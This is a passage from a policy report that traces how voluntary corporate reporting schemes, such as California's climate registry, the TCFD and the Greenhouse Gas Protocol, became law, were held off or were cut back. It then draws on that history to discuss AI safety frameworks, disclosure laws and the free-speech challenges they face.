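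American sites cut their emissions under a program that had never penalized anyone and did not require outside audits, so heavy enforcement was not necessary for these results. But a weakly checked report is much more reliable when it covers fuel, which a site buys and can weigh, than when it covers toxic gas leaking from a valve. AI safety tests seem closer to the gas leak, because the result depends heavily on how hard the company looked for problems.

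There are few enough frontier AI companies that one law could cover most of them, and they have strong reasons to study each other's reports. Unlike cement makers, though, they have no common unit for comparing themselves. If two labs run different tests for the same danger, they cannot tell which of them is doing worse. A law that requires each lab to publish a summary of the tests it chose to run would not solve this problem, even with a large fine for failing to publish.

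## How voluntary environmental schemes became law

Companies need a common method to file comparable reports, and voluntary schemes have sometimes developed one years before reporting became compulsory. California's greenhouse gas registry is a well-documented example.

### California's registry becomes a rule

California state senator Byron Sher tried twice in the late 1990s to pass a bill on greenhouse gases. The governor vetoed the first, and the second failed in 1999. Neither bill was very demanding. The vetoed one would mainly have had a state agency keep an inventory of emissions and advise on reducing them. At a hearing, business representatives suggested that Sher look for ways to encourage voluntary cuts, as Hanemann (2007) recounts in *How California Came to Pass AB 32*. Sher did so in his next bill, which became law in September 2000 and created the California Climate Action Registry,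 a nonprofit that recorded companies' emissions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1771* (2000) ruled out much of the selective reporting that utilities practiced in the federal 1605(b) registry. Under the bill, members had to report for the whole organization, not just for chosen plants or projects. A company that outsourced work had to remove those emissions from its baseline, so that the move would not look like a reduction. Members paid an approved outside firm to check their figures every year, and state officials were to join a random selection of the auditors' site visits. But members could still keep parts of their results confidential, and for the first three years they could report carbon dioxide alone.

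The legislature also warned that compulsory cuts might follow, and promised its "best efforts" to get early participants appropriate consideration if they did. This addressed a real worry that companies would be penalized for cutting early. Suppose two companies each emit 100 tons, and one cuts to 80 before any law exists. If a later law orders everyone to cut 10 percent from current levels, that company has to reach 72 tons, while the other only has to reach 90. With a verified baseline of 100 tons on file, the company that cut early can argue that it has already done its share.

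The registry opened in October 2002 with 23 members and had more than 90 by September 2006, when Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, signed the state's climate law, AB 32. The law began in 2004 as a bill to revise the registry's duties. In April 2006, its Democratic sponsors rewrote it to require emissions reports from major sources and to make binding a 2020 target that Schwarzenegger had set the year before.

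The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 32* (2006) required the state's air regulator to build the registry's methods into its reporting rule "where appropriate and to the maximum extent feasible". Companies that had joined the registry by the end of 2006 would not have to change their reporting significantly, except to make it complete and verifiable. The regulator could impose civil and criminal penalties.

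According to the *Initial Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2007), the California Air Resources Board's staff kept the registry's outside verification and most of its calculation methods, especially for cement plants and ordinary fuel burning. But they required a report from each facility instead of one for the whole company, allowed fewer choices of method, and required reporting of more gases sooner. They expected the rule to cover about 800 facilities, which produced 94 percent of the carbon dioxide from the state's industrial and commercial sites. The first compulsory reports were due in 2009, almost nine years after the law that created the registry.

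California would probably have made reporting compulsory even without the registry. Hanemann attributes the passage of AB 32 partly to chance and partly to the state's long history of regulating car pollution and energy use on its own. Schwarzenegger had come to office through a recall election, then moved to the political center after voters rejected every measure on a special ballot in 2005. Democrats saw a chance to compete with him on climate change. They wanted a binding limit on emissions, and they needed compulsory reports to enforce it. The fact that AB 32 began as a registry bill is weak evidence of the registry's influence, since in 2002 lawmakers had replaced the text of an unrelated bill to pass limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

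The registry's influence on the content of the rule is much easier to show. The regulator had only 15 months to write the rule, and one reason its staff gave for choosing which industries would report first was that the registry already had methods for them. They also included oil refineries, even though the registry had no finished method for refineries and the staff had to develop several new ones.

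### Nanomaterials: few volunteers, then a rule

The EPA's program for nanomaterials, which are engineered at the scale of billionths of a meter, left regulators much less to build on. In January 2008 the agency asked companies to send in what they already knew about the properties, uses and hazards of their materials. It also invited them to help produce new test data in a second, in-depth part of the program. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

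The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) says that by December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. The agency compared the submissions with two outside databases and estimated that companies were probably making nanoscale versions of 91 existing chemicals for sale. The submissions covered 28 of these, and only 15 of the 28 came with evidence of commercial production.

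The EPA wrote that the program "can be considered successful", which seems generous, though it admitted that many of the gaps in safety data remained and said it was considering using its compulsory powers. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put coverage at less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 nanomaterials. Coverage was poor by either measure, but this figure is lower than 28 out of 91 mostly because one chemical can come in many nanoscale forms.

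The EPA took another eight years to make reporting compulsory, proposing a rule in April 2015 and publishing the final version in January 2017. *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as the first federal environmental rule to require reporting specifically on nanoscale materials. The rule required much the same information as the voluntary program had requested. Companies had to report once on each existing form of a material, and once on any new form before they started making it (Federal Register, 2017).

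The EPA explained that the rule covered only existing information. It could make reluctant companies hand over their studies, but a company that had never tested its material for toxicity had none to submit. The voluntary program had exposed two problems, low participation and missing research, and the rule addressed only the first.

The voluntary program's failure gave the EPA a good argument for a compulsory rule, but it did not force the agency to act quickly. The EPA relied on a power to collect information under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, so it could have tried a compulsory rule in 2008. Trying the voluntary program first may have given the agency a better idea of what to ask for, but it also delayed the rule by several years, most of them after the agency knew how few companies had responded.

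Events in Europe make the link between the failure of voluntary schemes and compulsory reporting look weaker still. The UK ran a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials from 2006 to 2008 that failed, receiving only about a dozen submissions, yet no compulsory national register followed. France introduced a compulsory register without first waiting for a voluntary scheme to fail. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form there has had to declare it, and the register received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. The two countries' totals are not strictly comparable, because French distributors and professional users also file and one company can file many times.

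### Climate risk: a template written by officials

The TCFD's recommendations became law faster than either of these schemes. The task force published them in June 2017. In December 2020 the UK's financial regulator required companies in the top tier of the London stock market to state whether their reports followed the recommendations and to explain any gaps. Regulations under company law followed in 2022 and covered more than 1,300 large companies, including some unlisted ones.

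The UK rules copied the TCFD's four headings, added a legal duty and brought the information into annual reports, which directors have to approve. Voluntary reports had given little detail under two of the headings, strategy and metrics, so there was room for a compulsory rule to improve them. However, a company can still satisfy a compulsory heading with vague prose.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) built its 2023 climate standard on the same four headings. Companies using the standard must disclose more detail than under the TCFD, including emissions from their suppliers and customers. The ISSB is a private body, part of the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most of the world, so its standard binds companies only where a government adopts it.

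California turned the TCFD's voluntary recommendations into law most directly. Its 2023 law SB 261 requires companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $500 million to publish a climate risk report every two years, following those recommendations or a successor such as the ISSB standard. The law added a deadline and a penalty of up to $50,000 a year, but did not require an outside audit. A federal appeals court put the law on hold shortly before the first reports were due.

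The TCFD had official backing from the start, so it is a poor example of a private initiative that governments later adopted. The Financial Stability Board, which created it, consists largely of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its chair at the time, Mark Carney, was also governor of the Bank of England. Some of the institutions that commissioned the template could therefore enforce it. The UK had also required listed companies to report their emissions since 2013 and would probably have expanded its climate rules without the TCFD. But the TCFD probably explains why the UK, California and the ISSB settled on the same four headings.

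### A private accounting method in California law

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began outside government. The World Resources Institute, a research organization, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group, published the first edition of its corporate standard in 2001. The standard divides a company's emissions into three "scopes". For a bakery, scope 1 includes emissions from the gas it burns in its ovens, and scope 2 includes emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers nearly all other emissions connected with the business, such as those from growing the wheat and delivering the bread in another company's trucks.

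Companies used the method voluntarily for two decades, for example when they answered CDP's questionnaire. California's SB 253, also from 2023, then made it compulsory for companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $1 billion. They must report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, according to Carbon Accountable's *A Regulations Roadmap* (2024). Scott Wiener wrote SB 253 and later wrote the state's AI law, S.B. 53.

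SB 253 added outside assurance and penalties of up to $500,000 a year. The California Health and Safety Code's *§ 38532* lets companies reuse a report they have prepared for another government if it meets all the California requirements. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act*, would have had companies report to a nonprofit that already ran a voluntary reporting scheme.

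Lawmakers relied on the voluntary method more heavily in SB 253 than in AB 32. Under AB 32, the state's regulator started from the registry's methods in 2007 and rewrote the parts it found too loose. SB 253 refers companies to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and the state may adopt an alternative only after 2033. This spared the legislature much technical work, but it also lets two private organizations control much of what a California company has to count.

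The template probably mattered most in this case. California's regulator took little more than a year to write rules for measuring the fuel that a cement plant burns. Without a template, working out how a retailer should count the emissions of thousands of foreign suppliers would have taken far longer, and opponents could have called the bill unworkable. But an earlier bill by Wiener, based on the same protocol, failed in 2022, so the template cannot explain why the second attempt passed in 2023.

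The process also continued after the law passed. In December 2025, more than two years after the governor signed SB 253 and SB 261, the California Air Resources Board published its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for the first regulation to carry them out.

| Voluntary stage | Main trigger | What the law copied | What the law added | Years from scheme to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California registry, 2000 | Contest over a binding climate target | Calculation methods, outside verification | Facility reports, wider coverage, penalties | 6 |
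| EPA nanomaterials program, 2008 | Few submissions, little safety data | Most of the questions | A duty to answer, reports before new production | 9 |
| TCFD, 2017 | Governments' climate and finance plans | Four headings | Legal duty; in California, a penalty | 3 to 6 |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol, 2001 | A bill that passed on a later attempt | The whole accounting method | Revenue threshold, assurance, penalties | 22 |

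The years run to the adoption of the law or rule. Companies usually had to wait at least another year before they filed anything.

### A disaster, and a registry that stayed voluntary

Congress created the TRI in October 1986 after two chemical leaks, without building on any voluntary scheme. The first leak was at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal in December 1984. The second, the following August, was at a plant the company owned in West Virginia, and it sent more than 100 people to the hospital. The voluntary 33/50 Program came after the compulsory register, the reverse of the order in California.

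Bhopal was only one of the reasons for the law. New Jersey and several other states had already passed "right-to-know" laws about hazardous chemicals, and unions and environmental groups were campaigning for more. The disaster also doesn't explain the register's content well, because a yearly total of routine releases would not have warned anyone in Bhopal about a sudden leak. Congress addressed that danger in the emergency-planning sections of the same law. The disaster most likely determined when Congress acted and gave campaigners an opening for a measure they already wanted.

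The Department of Energy's 1605(b) registry had several of the features that seem to explain the other transitions. It had forms and methods that Congress could have made compulsory, hundreds of companies had used them, and researchers had shown publicly how badly the results misled readers. But Congress never required companies to use the registry. When it wanted national reporting, it gave the job to the EPA in a December 2007 spending law, and the EPA wrote its own rule for individual sites. The registry continued separately until 2011.

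The California and federal registries were both voluntary and covered the same gases, but California's required whole-company figures and outside checks, so a regulator could keep much of it. The federal registry let companies choose what to report, a central feature that a regulator would have had to replace. This contrast suggests that a voluntary scheme's design may affect whether it becomes law. The evidence is weak, however, because there are only two cases and California's politics were also much friendlier to climate law than federal politics.

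### What carries a scheme into law

A ready-made template seems to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. It reduces the work for officials and removes the objection that nobody knows how to measure what the law covers. The law also inherits the template's omissions unless someone looks for them. California's regulator corrected the registry's methods where they left companies too much choice, whereas the UK adopted the TCFD's headings with much of their vagueness.

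The failure of a voluntary program helps advocates of a law only if people can see that it failed. The EPA could show that its nanomaterials program had collected too little because two outside databases listed products that companies had not reported. Without those databases, the program's total of 123 materials might have looked respectable. In AI, anyone can check which companies have published the safety framework they promised at Seoul, but nobody outside a company has a list of the incidents it did not disclose.

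Companies that already report have a reason to want a law. If reporting costs $1 million a year, a law requiring it adds little to their costs but adds the full $1 million to those of each rival that doesn't report. Apple and Microsoft, which had published their emissions for years, backed SB 253. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large utility and a founding member of California's registry, also stood to gain an advantage over less efficient utilities under AB 32. Busterud told state senators in *Testimony of John W. Busterud* (2007) that the company's electricity produced about 40 percent as much carbon dioxide as the average utility's. He asked them not to penalize "early actors" and suggested allocating emission allowances to reward efficiency.

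Busterud also called PG&E the first investor-owned utility to support AB 32. But the Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2006), dated the day before the final vote, lists PG&E and another registry member, BP, as opposed to the bill unless it was amended. PG&E may well have changed its position once the governor and the legislature reached a deal that same day. Even so, this record is inconsistent with PG&E having led the campaign for the bill. Companies that reported their emissions early in California seem to have been more interested in the terms of the law than in getting one passed.

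They did get some favorable terms. The California Climate Action Registry's *Landmark Greenhouse Gas Bill Extends California Leadership on Global Warming* (2006) told members that they would receive special consideration and were "in a great place competitively". The practical benefits took longer to appear. While the regulator was still planning how to carry out the law, the registry acknowledged that it had not yet begun to consider members' registered baselines.

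Established companies sometimes ask for a national law because they already face several state laws. After the oil embargo of the 1970s, the federal government first set voluntary efficiency targets for household appliances, but California, New York and other states soon set compulsory standards. By 1986 six states had them, Hanemann writes, and manufacturers had come to prefer a single national standard that would override the states' differing rules. Congress passed one in 1987, and the voluntary targets had little to do with it.

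### Why four successes prove little

This chapter includes all four transitions because they ended in law. They help explain how a voluntary scheme becomes law, but they are almost no use for estimating how often that happens.

Suppose governments and industries launch 100 voluntary schemes, eight become law, and a researcher finds that six of those eight had a well-designed template. This is evidence that templates matter only if they were less common among the other 92 schemes, which the researcher did not study.

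| | Schemes with a good template | Of these, became law | Schemes without one | Of these, became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates are uncommon | 40 | 6 (15%) | 60 | 2 (3%) |
| Templates are common | 75 | 6 (8%) | 25 | 2 (8%) |

A template makes a law about four times as likely in the first row and makes no difference in the second. The eight successes are identical in both rows, so a researcher could not tell which row is true by studying them, however closely. Even in the first row, 34 of the 40 schemes with a good template never became law.

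Coglianese and Nash's estimate of roughly 500 voluntary environmental programs gives some idea of how many cases these four leave out. The four are not a complete count of the successes, and many of the 500 programs were never about reporting, so four in 500 is not a meaningful success rate. But the programs in the earlier chapters are not encouraging, since Climate Wise, Climate Challenge, Performance Track, the 33/50 Program and the 1605(b) registry all ended without becoming compulsory.

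A fairer test would follow every reporting scheme that began in a given period for the next 20 years, whatever became of it. How long the test runs would affect the answer. A researcher who stopped in 2011, ten years after the first edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, would have missed that California later made it compulsory.

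## How reporting law is held off, narrowed or repealed

Most of the voluntary programs in the earlier chapters never became law, and some companies may have joined them to help prevent that. Forestalling means voluntary action that makes a law less likely or weaker. A company may actually cut its pollution or publish its test results, but mainly because it would rather decide how much to do than have a legislature decide.

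### What the threat of a law is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treated forestalling as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If the two cannot agree, the legislature may or may not pass a law. The company will accept voluntary measures as long as

*V ≤ p × L*

Here *V* is the cost of the voluntary measures, *L* is the cost of complying with the law, and *p* is the chance that the law passes. If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the company will accept measures costing up to 30. At an 80 percent chance, it will accept up to 80.

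A voluntary agreement can achieve at least as much as the law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, note that agreements can lower costs by leaving companies more freedom in how they comply. Suppose the law would force a company to cut 50 tons of pollution at $2 million a ton, but the company could make voluntary cuts in its own way for $1.6 million a ton. The same 50 tons would then cost it $80 million instead of $100 million.

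| Chance of a law | Expected cut without an agreement | Largest cut the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 tons | 18.75 tons |
| 80% | 40 tons | 50 tons |

If the regulator cares only about the expected cut, any agreed cut between the two figures suits both sides. A regulator who bargains well can get the full 50 tons without a law when one is likely, but even the best bargainer gets fewer than 19 tons when one is unlikely.

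By the same arithmetic, the company has less reason to keep its promise if the law later becomes less likely. If an election reduces the chance of a law from 30 percent to 10, a company that agreed to spend 30 would now agree to only 10, and a purely voluntary agreement lets it cut back. In a group, each company would also prefer that the others pay to hold off the law.

### Making a campaign not worth the trouble

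Legislatures often act because people have organized to demand a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled companies that try to discourage such organizing. In their model, organizing takes citizens time and money, so they do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of citizens, and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20. They would gain 30 overall, so they campaign. But if the industry first takes voluntary measures worth 31 to the citizens, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. The citizens then don't campaign. They end up with 31 instead of 30, and the industry avoids the rest of the law.

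Both sides gain in this example because nobody spends anything on politics. Maxwell and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, even counting the cost of influencing policy. But the industry can offer less when organizing is expensive. If the campaign would cost 45, the industry can prevent it with measures worth just over 5. People who would have benefited from the law without helping to pay for the campaign may also lose a great deal, since the industry only has to satisfy those who would have organized.

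Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced toxic releases more where membership had grown. This fits the model, but conservation groups can also embarrass a company in the press or sue it under existing laws, so the companies may have been responding to that pressure as well as to the prospect of a new law.

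Organizing against severe AI risks is probably difficult, because the harm is uncertain and spread over a very large number of people, and knowing what to demand takes some expertise. If so, AI companies could forestall a law with fairly modest disclosures.

### How voters and officials respond

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) directly tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programs forestall regulation. They ran survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, who can all create demand for environmental regulation, and measured how each group responded when companies adopted such programs. The conservation organization Audubon helped them study the activists.

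Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect on activists and officials is more worrying, because they know more about the subject than most voters and might be expected to notice that a program is weak. But answering a survey is much easier than dropping a real campaign or bill, and in a real debate opponents would have a chance to point out the program's faults.

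The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. An industry therefore has a reason to recruit all its members to an undemanding program, and a prominent company that stays out can undermine the program. Not all AI companies have joined such programs. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the three main sets of commitments, and Meta refused to sign the EU code.

Coglianese and Nash describe a similar worry that government programs can make it look as if someone is already dealing with a problem, and so spare politicians a difficult decision. The programs also cost money. The EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programs in 2006.

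It is hard to tell outside an experiment whether a voluntary program has forestalled a law, because nobody knows which laws would otherwise have passed. Delay is easier to see. California's voluntary registry came six years before compulsory reporting, and the EPA's voluntary nanomaterials program came nine years before a compulsory rule.

The AI commitments did not prevent legislation either, since the EU, California and New York all acted within about two and a half years of the first White House promises, but they may have weakened it. The laws and bills that CSIS compared contain the same four basic duties as the Seoul commitments. Lawmakers may have found the commitments a convenient template, or companies may have already established how much they were willing to do and lawmakers did not ask for much more. Both may be true, and the texts alone do not show how much each contributed.

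### Two American agencies turn against their own rules

Opponents who fail to prevent a reporting duty can still try to undo it. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule that was narrower than its 2022 proposal. The proposal would have made many companies report scope 3 emissions, such as those of their suppliers and customers, but the final rule left these out. Business groups and Republican-led states sued anyway, and on April 4 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had dealt with the challenge.

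The SEC stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in March 2025, after a change of president, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). It then asked the appeals court to decide the case without its help. A decision against the rule would have spared the agency from having to repeal it. The court refused that September and told the SEC that it was the agency's responsibility to rescind, change or defend the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025).

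On May 8, 2026, the SEC told the court that it would not resume its defense and planned to reconsider the rule through public comment, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule* (2026). The same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and its fellow challengers asked the court to strike the rule down without waiting for the SEC to reconsider it. On May 29 the SEC proposed to rescind the entire rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of the agency's legal authority and, separately, bad policy (SEC, 2026). Comments closed on August 3, and the agency had not announced a final decision by early December. The rule therefore formally remains in place, although no company has ever had to file a report under it.

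Voluntary reporting has become an argument in the dispute over rescinding the SEC's climate disclosure rules. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), from the federal office that represents small businesses, includes the point that existing disclosure standards and "market-driven" frameworks may already capture the information. Public pension managers, who invest on behalf of government workers, disagreed, telling the SEC that the information is valuable and not always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Evidence from earlier voluntary reports mostly supports the pension managers, since companies that endorsed the TCFD's recommendations often wrote little about the figures investors needed.

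The EPA's greenhouse gas reporting program was much better established, with data going back to 2010. In September 2025 the EPA nevertheless proposed to end required reporting for nearly every industry, which it estimated would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. For most of the oil and gas industry, it proposed only to suspend the requirement until 2034. The agency had less freedom to abolish those reports because in 2022 Congress had tied them to a charge on methane emissions, which it later postponed to 2034. For the other industries, the requirement depended mainly on a rule the EPA had written itself.

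### Europe cuts back its own directive

Legislatures can also narrow or repeal reporting laws they have passed. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, would eventually have required about 50,000 companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The first group, mostly large listed companies, published reports in 2025. By then the European Commission had proposed narrowing the directive, arguing that reporting costs were making European companies less competitive.

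The EU first delayed its reporting directive by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. It then limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly revenue. The Commission's original proposal would have exempted about 80 percent of the companies covered, and the final thresholds exempted more. The EU also dropped a plan to adopt a stricter standard of outside checking later.

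Postponing the first reports made it easier for the EU to cut the requirements later. Companies that had not yet built a reporting system had a strong interest in repeal, because they would save more than those that had already paid for one. After the delay, most of the companies the EU later exempted never had to produce a report. The EU narrowed the duty a great deal, but the directive still requires the largest companies to report.

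### What survives of California's climate laws

Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024 over California's SB 253, which requires large companies to report emissions, and SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk. They argued that the laws violated free speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and unduly burdened interstate trade, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

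A federal district judge refused to block either law in August 2025. The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court had indicated it would not act before then. The business groups filed an emergency application with the Supreme Court (Morgan Lewis, 2025), and on November 18 the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold.

On November 9, 2026, the same court let California require reports on scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. It found that SB 253's scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. The first scope 1 and 2 reports were due the next day, and WilmerHale advised companies in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) that the decision did not change that deadline.

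The Chamber called the decision a victory, while the state attorney general's office defended the laws (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Stempel more accurately called the ruling a partial victory (*Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The decision is also preliminary, because the court considered only whether the challengers were likely to win.

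| Duty | Who created it | Who moved against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule, 2024 | Agency | Business groups and states, then the SEC | Never took effect; SEC proposed repeal in May 2026 |
| EPA greenhouse gas program, from 2010 | Agency, on instructions from Congress | The EPA | Proposal in September 2025 to end most reports |
| EU sustainability directive, 2022 | Legislature | The EU's own institutions | Applies to far fewer companies |
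| SB 253, scopes 1 and 2 | State legislature | Business groups | In force; first reports due November 10, 2026 |
| SB 253, scope 3, and SB 261 | State legislature | Business groups | On hold |

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have some of this protection, and how much they have depends on what a law makes them disclose.

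Courts are most lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can usually require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Many other rules about commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, where the government must show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary. A law that compels opinions on a disputed subject may face strict scrutiny. The government then needs a compelling reason and a narrowly written law, and it usually loses.

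Much therefore depends on how a court classifies the report. The Chamber described the California climate reports as "ideological" and "judgment-laden", according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The district judge found that the laws did not compel ideological or controversial speech. According to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the state's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the laws gave investors useful information and helped standardize what many companies already disclosed voluntarily. California thus cited voluntary reporting to defend a compulsory rule, whereas the SBA's notice cited it to support repealing one.

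The law firm FBT Gibbons thought the court's earlier order reflected a difference between narrative and measurement. SB 261 requires a company to describe its climate risks in words, while SB 253 requires mostly numbers. But this distinction doesn't fully explain the November decision, because scope 3 emissions are also reported as numbers. Unlike scopes 1 and 2, they cover the activities of other businesses, and calculating them requires many more assumptions. A requirement to report a number may lose some of its legal protection if a company must make many contestable judgments to produce it.

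Courts had narrowed reporting laws on these grounds before. A 2010 federal law required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had helped finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement to state that products had "not been found to be" free of such minerals, but left most of the reporting duty in place. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The same year, it blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess and report how their products might harm children.

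### From climate reports to AI

Opponents have already used the free-speech argument against AI laws. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. The blocked parts included a requirement to label parody, which failed because the label would have filled the whole screen of the video in question. That law concerned what users post, so xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is a more direct test of what developers can be required to disclose about their own models.

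AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data (IAPP, 2026). xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the statute modest but thinks the case is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments.

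Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land (2026). His decision did not settle the constitutional questions, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said it expected a decision later in the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. In its brief to the court, the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can weaken large technology companies' control over information about their systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

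California told the Ninth Circuit that its AI disclosure law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Lawfare argues that the level of scrutiny the court chooses could affect many other AI transparency laws, and that lawmakers underestimate how much their drafting matters.

A win for xAI would be more informative than a loss. A summary of datasets is close to plain fact, so if California cannot require one, laws that require safety reports would be in serious trouble. A win based only on trade secrets would matter less, since many safety reports can leave those out. If California wins, companies could still challenge safety laws, because a safety framework contains judgments about which risks are severe and how much risk is acceptable. In this it resembles an SB 261 climate risk report more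 than a training-data summary. A state could reply that it lets each company write its own framework and does not dictate an opinion, but companies could also choose their own words under SB 261.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring companies to report more facts and fewer opinions. Others could in principle verify a company's report that it searched 141,006 test records and found three break-ins, whereas a report that the remaining risk is low is an opinion. Specific facts are also easier to compare between companies, so a duty to report them may be more useful to readers and easier to defend in court. But it would leave out some of what regulators most want to know, such as why a company thought a model was safe enough to release.

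### What made some duties last

A reporting rule is harder to repeal when a statute requires it, as the 40-year history of the Toxics Release Inventory shows. In December 2006 the EPA loosened the register's rules. For many chemicals, it raised the limit for using a short form without release figures from 500 to 5,000 pounds. Several states sued, and Congress restored the old limit in 2009. The agency could adjust details but could not abolish the register, because Congress had created it. By contrast, the SEC and the EPA could propose repealing their climate rules without a vote in Congress.

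A statute offers less protection when the legislature changes its mind, as the EU's did, or when a court finds a constitutional problem. It also helps a rule survive if companies have started reporting. The SEC suspended its climate rule before any company had filed, so investors had no reports to lose. By 2006, in contrast, journalists, researchers and local campaigners had used the toxics register for well over a decade and could explain what the short forms would hide. Having users does not guarantee that a program will survive, however. The EPA proposed to end its greenhouse gas program even though researchers and companies had used the data for years.

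Reporting requirements are less vulnerable to repeal when several jurisdictions have them. A large American company that escapes the SEC rule may still have to report its emissions under SB 253 if it does business in California, and under the EU directive if its European business is big enough. Neither the SEC nor the EPA can repeal those laws. Support from outside government can also help. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies, reaffirmed its backing for the California laws after the November decision. But differing state laws also give companies a reason to seek a national law that overrides them (federal preemption), and a weak one could remove several reporting duties at once.

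The AI laws already have two of these advantages, because legislatures passed them and more than one jurisdiction has them. The reports they require are too new to have many established users. Insurers could use them to set premiums, and companies could check them before buying a model. Both groups would then lose from repeal, but only if the reports contain information that developers would not have published anyway in a system card.

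## How company safety frameworks entered state and EU law

The first AI safety laws center on the safety framework, a type of document lawmakers adopted from the companies they were regulating. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and people worried about AI risk soon began arguing over whether such policies would lead to regulation or replace it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the idea of responsible scaling policies, thought they would help bring about regulation (*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, 2023). He did not see them as a substitute for law, because some developers would never adopt one and nobody would properly oversee those that did. But he thought the policies would show regulators what companies already did, which could justify a rule and give regulators something to improve on. They would also make it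 more respectable to say that AI development might need serious precautions. METR, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), likewise called the policies a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023), who was working on European and international AI standards, predicted that these policies would do harm. He complained that they never specified how much risk was acceptable. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, whereas Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Campos argued that policymakers would therefore struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one. He expected labs to push hard for weak policies, and policymakers to accept them because they seemed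 to offer safety without slowing anything down.

One commenter replied to Campos that everyone already agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that the important question was whether lawmakers would get another chance. Passing a weak law early may make a better one easier to pass if AI develops slowly enough for lawmakers to revise it, but the weak law may be the last if AI develops very fast. The commenter expected lawmakers to keep getting chances to legislate as AI became more important to the economy.

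### One clause, from company policy to statute

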